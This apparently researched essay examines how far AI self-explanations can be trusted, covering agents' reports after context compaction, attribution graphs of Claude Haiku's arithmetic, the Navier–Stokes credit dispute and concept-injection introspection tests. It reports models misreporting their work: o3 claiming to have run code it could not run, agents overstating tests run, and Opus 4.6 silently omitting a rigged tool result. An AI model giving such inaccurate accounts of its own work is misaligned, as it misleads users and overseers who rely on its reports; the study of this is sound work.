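For example, suppose a model predicts that an employee will leave, and explains that anyone who joined recently is likely to leave. The model uses a points system. A recent start counts for 3 points, and low pay, overtime and a long commute count for 1 each. The model predicts that an employee will leave if the total is 3 or more. This employee joined recently and has low pay, no overtime and a short commute, for a total of 4.

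Changing one or two of these features gives ten altered records, and the stated rule and the points system agree on all of them. The total is at least 3 if the recent start stays and at most 2 if it goes. An observer who believed the explanation would therefore predict all ten answers correctly. But suppose three features change, so that the employee joined long ago, works overtime and has a long commute. The overtime, long commute and low pay add up to 3 points, so the model predicts that the employee will leave, while the observer predicts that the employee will stay.

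Mayne and colleagues' altered records also differ in at most two features, a limit they chose so that the explanation would still be relevant. When they tested one model with greater distances, the gain shrank. Testing more distant cases would expose the false rule in the example, but such tests can't establish in general how a model works. Two procedures can give the same output for every possible input and still work differently, as the network that adds with waves and a person who carries digits do. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, not as an account of the model's internal computation. "Gemma is misled by the names of the inputs" is a well-supported claim about behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the names produce the error.

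An accurate explanation can also score zero. If a model based its answer on the patient's age and every predictor had already guessed that, the explanation wouldn't improve their predictions. A complete list of the features active in each layer might be accurate but useless to a predictor who didn't know how to use it. So the gain measures how much an explanation helps a particular audience predict nearby cases. A high gain is evidence against a completely invented explanation, but it is weak evidence for any specific account of the model's steps.

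Most people may not need to know the steps a model followed. Mayne and colleagues argue that explanations are useful mainly because they help users predict how the model will behave on similar inputs. A company that screens thousands of similar records may need little more than that, provided it first tests the explanations on its own records.

In their position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues also emphasise practical value, but they mean helping people make better decisions, not better predictions of the model. They propose experiments that compare the accuracy, time and workload of people's decisions with and without an explanation. They don't offer this as a replacement for faithfulness, and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon." This seems too strict for explanations that people treat as arguments to check for themselves, a use the paper also recommends,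 but it is right for someone who acts on the explanation as a true account of the model. For example, a bank that tells a rejected applicant to pay off a debt is assuming that this applicant would have been accepted without the debt, and an average improvement in decisions over thousands of cases can't guarantee that.

The bank can often find out directly by giving the model the same application without the debt. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model can test the altered input instead of predicting the result. The explanation then helps the bank choose which alteration to try, and a false one leads to little more than a wasted run. But it can't help the bank test for influences it leaves out, and nothing in GPT-5.2's explanation would have prompted anyone to swap the genders.

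## What is an agent reporting from when it describes a long piece of work?

A bank can rerun a loan decision in seconds because the model reads one application and gives one answer. It is harder to repeat the work of an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and that may work for hours or days. Afterwards, people want to know what the agent did as well as why, such as whether it ran the tests, which sources it read and what it tried first. A complete log would answer most of these questions because they are about events, but the agent usually has far less than that to report from.

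### What the agent can still read

A model's weights stay the same during a task, so anything it knows about its own earlier steps must come from its input, or context. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to working memory. The context includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, documents, the results of tool calls, and the model's own earlier output. Most current Claude models can take in up to 1 million tokens.

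Suppose an engineer asks an agent whether it ran the tests that morning. If the command and its output are still in its context, the agent can read them and answer correctly. This isn't introspection, because anyone with the same text could give the same answer.

The agent has no log of its activations, but attention can draw on activations for the text still in its context, which are either cached or recomputed. When software removes text from the context, the agent loses the activations for that text too. If a different model takes over the conversation, it computes its own activations for the old text, which are not the ones that produced it.

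### What gets lost

An agent often loses its earlier reasoning before anything else. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for GPT-5.5, describes a conversation in which the software keeps each message for the next step but discards the reasoning. A user who then asked how GPT-5.5 had reached an answer could be asking about text the model no longer had. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave developers a setting that lets the model reuse its earlier reasoning, and *Using GPT-6* lists the same feature for the newer models.

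Recent Claude models keep earlier reasoning by default, but Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes several ways they can lose it. Each model can read the reasoning of only some other models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, can't read Claude Fable 5.1's. The model can change without the user asking, for instance when one model refuses a request and another takes over. The software then leaves out any reasoning the new model can't read, without an error message. If the user next asks "Why did you do that?", the answer comes from a model that didn't do the work and can't see the reasoning behind it.

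A model can also have access to reasoning that its user can't read. Anthropic sends developers an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which their software passes back to the model on later turns. Google's *Thought Signatures* describes a similar arrangement for Gemini.

Long tasks eventually fill the context. The usual remedy is compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes as replacing older turns with a summary that Claude writes. Developers can keep the latest turns word for word, or write their own summary instructions if the default summary leaves out something important. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a digest of the company's advice, the coding agent Claude Code keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and drops redundant tool outputs. It then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. This is a sensible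 way to finish the work, but it keeps a poor history because the summary may omit a failed attempt or the exact output of a test once it no longer matters to the work.

An engineer can read a summary written in English, but OpenAI's version is encrypted, and OpenAI's *Compaction* calls it "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". So the engineer can't read it to find out what information the agent still has about its earlier work. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that developers can also clear old tool results or old reasoning without summarizing them.

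Some of the work may never have been in the agent's context. Agents often hand parts of a task to subagents, which are copies of a model with their own contexts. In Anthropic's system, a subagent might read dozens of files, but Anthropic notes that only its final message returns to the agent that started it. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes much the same design, in which a root agent combines the subagents' results into a final answer. When the root agent describes what "I" did, part of its account therefore comes from the subagents' reports.

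### A false account with nothing concealed

Suppose the engineer asks an agent to make a slow web page load faster. The agent tries storing old results, which doesn't help, and then wrongly blames the images. While reading an error message about something else, it notices that a database table has no index, which would let the database find rows quickly. It adds one, and the page loads in a second. A subagent runs 40 of the program's 300 tests, the ones for that part of the program, and replies, "All tests pass." Then the agent's context fills up, and it writes a summary: "Page was slow because of a missing index. Added index. All tests pass."

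The engineer now asks how the agent found the problem and whether it ran the full set of tests. From the summary, it seems most likely that the agent measured where the time was going, found a slow query and added the index, as a competent engineer would. "All tests pass" also suggests that all 300 tests were run. The agent gives both answers and both are false, although neither it nor the subagent tried to hide anything. The agent could have correctly answered "I have no record of that", but only if it had noticed the gap in its notes.

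Developers can look for such gaps in advance. A guide from Anthropic on long-running research agents covers how to test what survives a summary. For example, a developer could write down ten facts about the work before compaction and ask the agent about them afterwards, including some that the summary left out. The agent should answer the questions that the summary covers and admit that it can't answer the rest.

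### Reports of work that never happened

Agents also describe work that never happened. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an OpenAI reasoning model. o3 had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run some. In one conversation it gave the user a number and said a program had confirmed it was prime. When the user objected that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. It also claimed to have run code on a MacBook Pro.

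Transluce suggested that o3's reasoning disappeared between turns, so it no longer had the information it needed to answer questions about its method. This could explain why o3 guessed. It doesn't explain why o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop, because a model's context shows whether it has a tool for running code. Transluce also suggested that o3 had learned in training to expect tools, and that its training may have rewarded convincing answers.

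Halstead and Westover studied similar behaviour in a smaller model, o3-mini, by asking for the result of some code and insisting that the model carry out every step exactly. They point out that when a model without visible reasoning falsely claims to have done this, the cause could be hallucination, a wish to please, or deliberate deception. They argue that a reasoning model's chain of thought often reveals that the deception is intentional. The remedy depends on the cause. Better notes would help an agent that is filling a gap, but not one that knows it skipped the work.

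OpenAI measured the problem when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. On impossible coding tasks, it rated o3 as deceptive about 47 per cent of the time and GPT-5 with reasoning about 17 per cent. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the rates were 4.8 and 2.1 per cent. Both models are now old. *Using GPT-6* praises Astra for communicating transparently but gives no error rate for its reports.

Even a low error rate adds up in a long report. Suppose each statement an agent makes about its work has a 1 per cent chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that a report with 50 such statements contains at least one false one is:

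1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

A rate per response and a rate per statement can give very different impressions of the same agent. To calculate the rate per statement, researchers would have to compare each statement with the logs. A second model that reads only the final report can't do this, because "I ran all 300 tests" looks the same whether or not it is true.

### Where did the Navier–Stokes proof come from?

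In September 2026, a dispute broke out over where the ideas came from in a proof by OpenAI's agents that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. The Lean check of the proof was irrelevant to that question.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the work began on 1 September, after staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven famous questions. OpenAI gave agents all the problems that were still open, with different groups trying different versions of each. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and put them into later prompts. The agents finished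 the proof about 88 hours after the work began.

The rumours turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Willison, they had been working on the same family of problems for almost a year, with a lot of help from Claude and Codex. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that on 15 August they obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations with smooth forcing (a smooth outside force acting on the fluid). OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also uses a smooth force. Buckmaster said that almost nobody else he knew of was taking this approach, and that hearing the word "forced" was a warning sign. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. He also wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI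 had used the data and that he was accusing no one.

OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public. It thought it unlikely, but couldn't rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later it took a firmer position. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a statement that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the last two months to have influenced the system, even through training. This is a substantial denial because those two months include the August breakthrough, but it doesn't cover most of the project, and the earlier drafts may already have contained the approach.

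A similar method is weak evidence of copying here, because both sides had a common source. Quanta Magazine reports that both relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who developed the forcing strategy. The official statement of the problem also includes versions with a smooth force, and OpenAI says it gave these to some of its agents. The company points out that its Euler result is for a fluid with no outside force, unlike the pair's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the two approaches appeared to differ, but Live Science reports that Buckmaster disputes this. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, concludes that there is no basis for saying that OpenAI trained on the unpublished proof. That is a fair reading of the public evidence, though much of it consists of OpenAI's own statements.

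Asking the model might not have settled the matter, because no single agent could have read more than a tiny part of the record. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents had shared the writing equally, each would have produced 13 million tokens, or 13 times what fits into the context of a current Claude model. OpenAI also switched partway through to a further trained version of the model, which finished the proof.

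Influence through training would be even harder for the model to report. Training on a draft changes the weights slightly, as does training on each of a vast number of other texts, and it leaves no record of which text an idea came from. If the data had been de-identified, Buckmaster's name might never have appeared next to the idea. The model could therefore say "I have never seen that work" with equal confidence whether or not the drafts had been in its training data. An admission that it had seen them would be little more reliable, since a leading question can produce a false one, as Mehta's experiment with hints showed.

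The only influence OpenAI acknowledges is that the rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge helped persuade people there to start the project. The agents couldn't have known this unless someone put it into a prompt. If Buckmaster is right, the people involved gave incomplete accounts too. He says OpenAI first told him the model had simply been given the problem, and that he learned only during the call about the team behind the effort and the easier problems it had tried first. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, has called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory". The two also disagree about whether Bubeck tried to have Alpöge removed as an author. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denies it.

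Records could settle more than testimony could. Logs of the agents' prompts and the web pages they opened would show whether the pair's work had reached the agents directly. Records of the training data would show whether it included any of the Codex sessions. The type of account Buckmaster used also matters, because OpenAI says it doesn't train on data sent through its programming interface without consent. Live Science found it unclear which type he had used. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation, which could examine such records without publishing them.

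If the drafts turned out to be in the training data, someone would still have to show that they affected the result. The direct test would be to train the model again without them and repeat the search, preferably several times. OpenAI said a customer would have paid about $15 million for a single effort of this kind, and that figure doesn't include training a second model.

### Matching the check to the claim

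Most everyday claims take far less work to check. A log can show that something happened, and a rerun can show whether a result holds up. A claim that one thing led to another calls for an intervention.

Suppose an agent says that it got the idea for a proof from a certain lemma, a minor result used to prove a larger one. The log shows that it read the lemma before it first wrote down the idea, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it. A researcher therefore restarts the agent 40 times from a point just before it read the lemma, leaving the lemma out in half of the runs. The idea turns up in 12 of the 20 runs with the lemma and in 3 of the 20 without it. If reading the lemma never prevents the idea, the share of the 12 successes that were due to the lemma is about:

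(12 − 3) / 12 = 75 per cent

The agent's claim is probably true, but there is about a one in four chance that it would have had the idea anyway. This estimate is rough because there were so few runs.

*Using GPT-6* recommends something similar to the first half of this check. If Astra pauses unexpectedly, developers can ask it to name the instruction file that made it stop and quote the relevant line. Anyone can then check the quotation against the file. To find out whether that line caused the pause, the developer has to delete it and rerun the task.

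| Claim | How to check it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the test" | Find the command and its output in the tool log, including the logs of subagents. Run the test again on the final version. | The agent may have run only some of the tests, or changed the code afterwards. |
| "I used this source" | Check that the agent opened the source and that the source supports the statement. Repeat the task several times without it. | The agent may have known the answer already and looked for a source later. |
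| "I tried three approaches" | Count the attempts in the full transcripts and saved files, since a summary may leave some out. | People may disagree about what counts as a separate approach. |
| "This idea came from that lemma" | Check that the lemma came first. Restart from just before it, with and without the lemma, and compare how often the idea appears. | The agent may know the lemma from training, in which case removing it from the context has little effect. |
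| "I stopped because the instructions told me to" | Look up the quoted line, delete it, and run the task again. | Another instruction may have the same effect. |
| "I never saw their work" | Search the prompts, the tool logs and the training data. If the work is there, retrain without it. | Someone who had seen the work may have passed on an idea in different words. |

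## What does a look inside show when a model explains its arithmetic?

Logs can show which commands an agent ran, but not how a model adds two numbers without writing out its steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known comparison of such a calculation with the model's explanation of it. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. Haiku answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

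Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 by a different method from the one it describes, using two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum would give the right answer. The model doesn't need to carry a 1, because the estimate already takes both whole numbers into account.

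The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in an addition table. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain why a model needs such entries. A feature switches on when its total input passes a threshold. Suppose a feature takes one input, g, from the left number and another, h, from the right, and is meant to switch on whenever the numbers add up to 5. It has to respond to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3. But:

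[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If both totals on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must pass it too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs a step between the two numbers and their sum, which the table entries provide.

### Building an attribution graph

To trace these paths, the researchers first built a simpler stand-in for Haiku's feed-forward blocks. This second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, was trained to reproduce the blocks' outputs using features instead of neurons, with only a few features active at a time. It had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Replacing the blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model, and people can label its features by looking at the texts that activate them.

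The replacement model makes mistakes, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as error terms that nobody can interpret. They also copy Haiku's attention patterns, which determine where in the text each position gets its information. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another is now a simple product:

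effect = activity of the first feature × weight of the connection

Suppose "ends in 6" has an activity of 2 and a connection of weight 1.5 to the feature for 6 and 9, so it contributes 3. If "ends in 9" contributes 4 and the threshold is 5, the feature for 6 and 9 switches on only when both digits are present.

An attribution graph maps these effects from the prompt to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the weak ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the features, which still account for about 80 per cent of the behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand and name each group.

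The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues intervened in Haiku itself. When they reversed the activity of the "ends in 6" features, Haiku answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, for 6 plus 6, but Haiku answered 91. They therefore warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

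The answer 98 also fits the carrying method, because 9 plus 9 carries a 1 just as 6 plus 9 does. Another result from the same experiment is better evidence against carrying. When the researchers suppressed the last-digit features, the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. If the tens digit had depended on a carry from the ones, those features should have changed.

Haiku also uses the feature for 6 and 9 outside ordinary sums. In one list of references, it has to predict the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

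### How much the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even there they believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. According to Anthropic, understanding the graph for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

Ameisen and colleagues measured several of the gaps. Without the corrections for each prompt, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in about half of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but without great confidence. Haiku's transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. When the researchers made the same change in the corrected replacement and in the original model, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later,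 but the differences grew a lot over the following layers.

Because the attention patterns are copied, a graph can also omit part of how the model reached its answer. On a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on attention.

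A transcoder can also reproduce a model's outputs without computing them the way the model does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose workings the researchers already knew. The transcoder replaced a computation with several steps with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same results. The usual training penalty for activating many features can encourage this. Evidence that it happens in real language models is still preliminary.

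The interventions support the finding that Haiku used two paths to add 36 and 59. It is harder to establish that Haiku did not also carry, because a carry could be hidden in the part of the computation that the transcoder missed.

### Real, invented and backwards calculations

Haiku explained its sum after answering, but Lindsey and colleagues also studied reasoning it wrote before answering. In one problem, it had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph contained features for the square root of 64, so Haiku had apparently done the calculation it described.

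Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't work out directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and Anthropic found no trace of the calculation it claimed to have run. The researchers concluded that it was probably guessing, though possibly with some skill, since the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

In a third version, the user claimed to have solved the cosine problem by hand and got 4. Haiku was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so 0.8 could look like a rounded result. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Haiku's answer moved away from 0.8.

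They also changed the answer that the user suggested. On the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the number the user suggested. On the square root problem, it always calculated the root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. Anyone with a chat window could run this test and find that Haiku's cosine answer depended on the user's suggestion. They could also guess that Haiku had divided by 5, but the graph and the interventions provide direct evidence that it did.

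Lindsey and colleagues admit that the problems were somewhat artificial and that they had a clear idea of what they would find. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would have a harder job. The graph also doesn't show why Haiku used the user's answer at all, because that again depends on attention.

### Was the carrying story false?

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku can add but has no insight into how it does so. They think the ability to add and the ability to explain addition come from different parts of training. On their account, a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations people have written, but it has to learn to add internally without any such guide. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. Their graph of the conversation traces how Haiku produced the answer 95, not how it produced the words "carried the 1", so they know much more about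 how it did the sum than about how it wrote the explanation.

One objection is that Haiku may have taken the question as a request to justify the answer. A teacher who asks a pupil "How did you get that?" often wants to see working, and carrying the 1 is a correct and familiar way to show that the answer is 95. In that case, Haiku answered a slightly different question well. But it wrote in the past tense, as if describing what it had done, and most users would take that literally. The researchers could have asked Haiku to distinguish the method it used from the one taught in school, but they report only one wording of the question.

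The carrying explanation might also be true at a higher level of description, if each of its steps matched some group of steps inside the model. Adding 6 and 9 roughly matches the table entry that leads to a sum ending in 5, but Lindsey and colleagues found nothing that matched carrying the 1 or adding 3, 5 and 1. So the explanation is a valid proof that 36 + 59 = 95, but only a partly correct account of how Haiku got the answer.

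The explanation is also a single reply from one small model that is now two years old. It proves that a model can add correctly and describe the wrong method, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether larger models do it less.

### Other accounts of how models add

Researchers who have studied other models describe addition in quite different terms. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that these models represent a number a roughly as a point on a helix, with the coordinates:

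a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first coordinate records the size of the number. Each pair of waves works like a clock with T hours. On the ten-hour clock, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9. Moving nine hours forward from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of 95. On the hundred-hour clock, moving 59 hours forward from 36 leads to 95.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the positions of the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the position of the sum, and later blocks turn that position into the answer.

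To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, then inserted activations for the original number and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. The original activations raised the score by 8.34. Points calculated from the helix formula, with only nine coordinates, raised it by 7.21, and a standard statistical summary raised it by 6.13. So the helix captures most of what GPT-J uses. The researchers suspect the model combines the positions with a formula such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they couldn't isolate this step. They also say the clock may be only one of several methods a model uses together.

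Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found groups of neurons that each control one digit of the answer. They worked mainly with two Llama 3 models and OLMo 2, on three-digit sums without carries. In their example, the model computes 347 + 231 = 578. When they replace the activity of the neurons for the units digit with their activity from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer changes to 573, with only the last digit taken from the other sum.

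The swap often failed. In Llama 3 8B, it produced exactly the intended answer in 51 per cent of cases for units, 33 per cent for tens and 68.5 per cent for hundreds. The rates for the much larger Llama 3 70B were about half as high. The groups were also very large. In the layers studied, about 60 per cent of Llama 3 8B's feed-forward neurons belonged to one of them. By contrast, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a circuit of just 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that handles sums of plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Some of this difference must come from the definition of a circuit, because Baeumel and colleagues counted every neuron whose activity varied strongly with the digits, whether or not the model's answer depended on it.

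| Account | Models | Sums | How the model gets the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two-digit | Estimates the size, finds the last digit, and combines them |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Numbers up to 99 | Moves round clocks of different sizes |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B | Three-digit, mostly without carries | Finds each digit with a separate group of neurons |

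The three accounts agree fairly well about the last digit. Haiku's last-digit path, the ten-hour clock and the units neurons could all be the same kind of computation. Ameisen and colleagues also consider the clock method broadly consistent with their account, although some of Haiku's features, such as those for sums that start with 9, don't fit a description in terms of waves.

The findings disagree mainly about the other digits. Haiku seems to estimate the size of the whole sum, while Llama 3 seems to find the tens and hundreds separately. The models may have learned different methods. They were also tested on different sums, and sums without carries make it easier for a model to treat each digit separately.

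Baeumel and colleagues ran one experiment with carries, on Llama 3 8B. They again started from 347 + 231, but replaced the activity of the units neurons with their activity from 347 + 415, where 7 plus 5 makes 12. If the units neurons passed on a carry, the answer should have been 582, but the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The researchers conclude that another part of the model probably handles carries. If they are right, "I carried the 1" would be closer to the truth for Llama 3 than for Haiku, although Llama 3 would still find its digits in parallel rather than from right to left.

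### Longer sums and newer models

An estimate and a last digit are enough to add 36 and 59, but not to add ten-digit numbers, because an estimate gives only the first few digits. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied such sums in newer open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It reports that classifiers could read both the sum of the digits in each column and the carry from the column to its right in the models' activations. In one count, 657 of 705 errors were off by one, as they would be if the model had added the digits correctly but got the carry wrong.

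One model may use different methods for numbers of different lengths. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a formula for how accuracy falls as a task gets longer. On addition, the formula fitted the results of a DeepSeek model and Gemini Flash but failed completely for Gemini Pro, whose errors followed no regular pattern. When the researchers made Gemini Pro follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure and write out each step, the formula fitted. They suspect the model had been switching methods. This evidence is indirect, but if they are right, even a correct account of how Gemini Pro added two short numbers could be wrong for longer ones.

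Reading a carry from a model's activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this on Olmo-3-7B. Classifiers could again read the carries. Dalton then tried to swap the activity that represented a carry between pairs of sums, chosen so that the swap should change only one digit of the answer. In the fully trained model, one method produced the predicted answer in 8 of 64 pairs, and another never did. Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places, or the model may spread the carry over many parts. Dalton also points out that earlier studies of addition had not found a mechanism that researchers could alter to change both the digit and the carry correctly, and therefore doubts that those studies found the whole method.

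Nobody seems to have repeated the original comparison on a 2026 model by asking it how it added two numbers and tracing the same sum. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 does describe using attribution graphs in the model's safety assessment, and Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* recounts a related case. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a problem with the answer 491 and a code tool that returned 492. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the tool had been rigged. Opus reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. In the attribution graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91, which came from the problem, outweighed one for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool. A user who saw that Opus had run the code would naturally have assumed that 491 came from the tool.

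A model's claim that it carried the 1 can be false if it did the sum in one step, but largely true if it wrote out its working. Haiku had to answer 36 + 59 in one word, so it did the whole sum in its activations. Olmo wrote out its reasoning, and when Dalton stopped the fully trained model from reading back its own statements about carries, its later predictions changed more than when Dalton blocked random passages. The written reasoning also made Olmo's answers about 6 percentage points more accurate. If such a model writes "carry the 1", uses that line to get the next digit, and later says that it carried the 1, its explanation is at least a fair description of the written procedure.

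## Can a model observe its own internal states?

People also misreport how they reached a decision. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described people who confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when an interviewer suggested that position had mattered, nearly all denied it.

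People describe their reasons much more accurately for some decisions. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) cites research comparing the weight people say they give each feature of an option with the weight their choices reveal. The highest correlation found so far is about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. So people sometimes know their reasons and sometimes make up plausible ones, and a listener may not be able to tell which.

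Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 resembles Nisbett and Wilson's cases, but one false report doesn't show that models never have access to their own activations. The design of transformers allows such access, so researchers have tested whether models use it.

### Four criteria

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that such a demonstration requires the model's report to be accurate, which Haiku's was not. The report must also be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating something from its training.

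Another criterion is internality, which means that the state has to influence the report directly, not through text the model has already written. If a model has mentioned the sea in three replies in a row, it can infer from those replies that something is making it mention the sea, but anyone reading the conversation can infer the same thing.

The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher stimulates the activations for "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as it usually would, and the stimulation then makes "love" the most likely next word. The report is accurate and depends on the internal state rather than on earlier text, but the model registered nothing about that state before producing the word. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. Making "love"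 more likely doesn't by itself produce a "yes", so a correct answer suggests an extra step in which the model registered the effect of the stimulation. Lindsey considers this indirect evidence and doesn't claim to have found the representation itself.

### Planting a concept

To check a model's report about an internal state, a researcher has to know what the state is. Lindsey therefore puts a known concept into the model's activations, a method called concept injection.

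Suppose the concept is bread. Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, just before it replies. Subtracting the average activations for the same prompt with other words leaves a vector, v, that stands for bread in particular. In a new conversation, Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network and will do so in half of the trials. The model then has to say whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. In the injection trials, software replaces the activations h at the chosen layer with:

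h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the injection, which starts just before the question and continues while the model answers. The model receives the same text in both kinds of trial, so it can't find the answer in the text.

Another model scores the replies. A reply counts as a success only if it is coherent, names the right concept, and reports an injected thought before mentioning that concept. The order matters because a model could otherwise write "bread", notice the odd word in its own text, and conclude that someone had injected it.

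Lindsey tested nine Claude models, all of them now old. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the best strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The other released models had lower rates. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. If the true false-alarm rate were 3 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 100 trials would be:

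0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

The true rate of false alarms is therefore probably below 3 per cent, far too low to explain the successes. Some unreleased versions, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, often gave false alarms. Models that had only learned to predict text did too, and none of these did better on injected trials than their false alarms would predict.

Even Opus 4.1 usually failed. A weak injection often had no visible effect, and a strong one could take over the reply. When "vegetables" was injected, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. When "ocean" was injected, it denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

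Injections might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not answer yes more often. The model might also answer yes because doing so lets it mention the concept. To test this, Lindsey told it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still detected injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

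Explaining the experiment to the model seems to matter a great deal. When Lindsey asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept. Most users who ask a model about its reasoning don't first explain which part of its network to report on.

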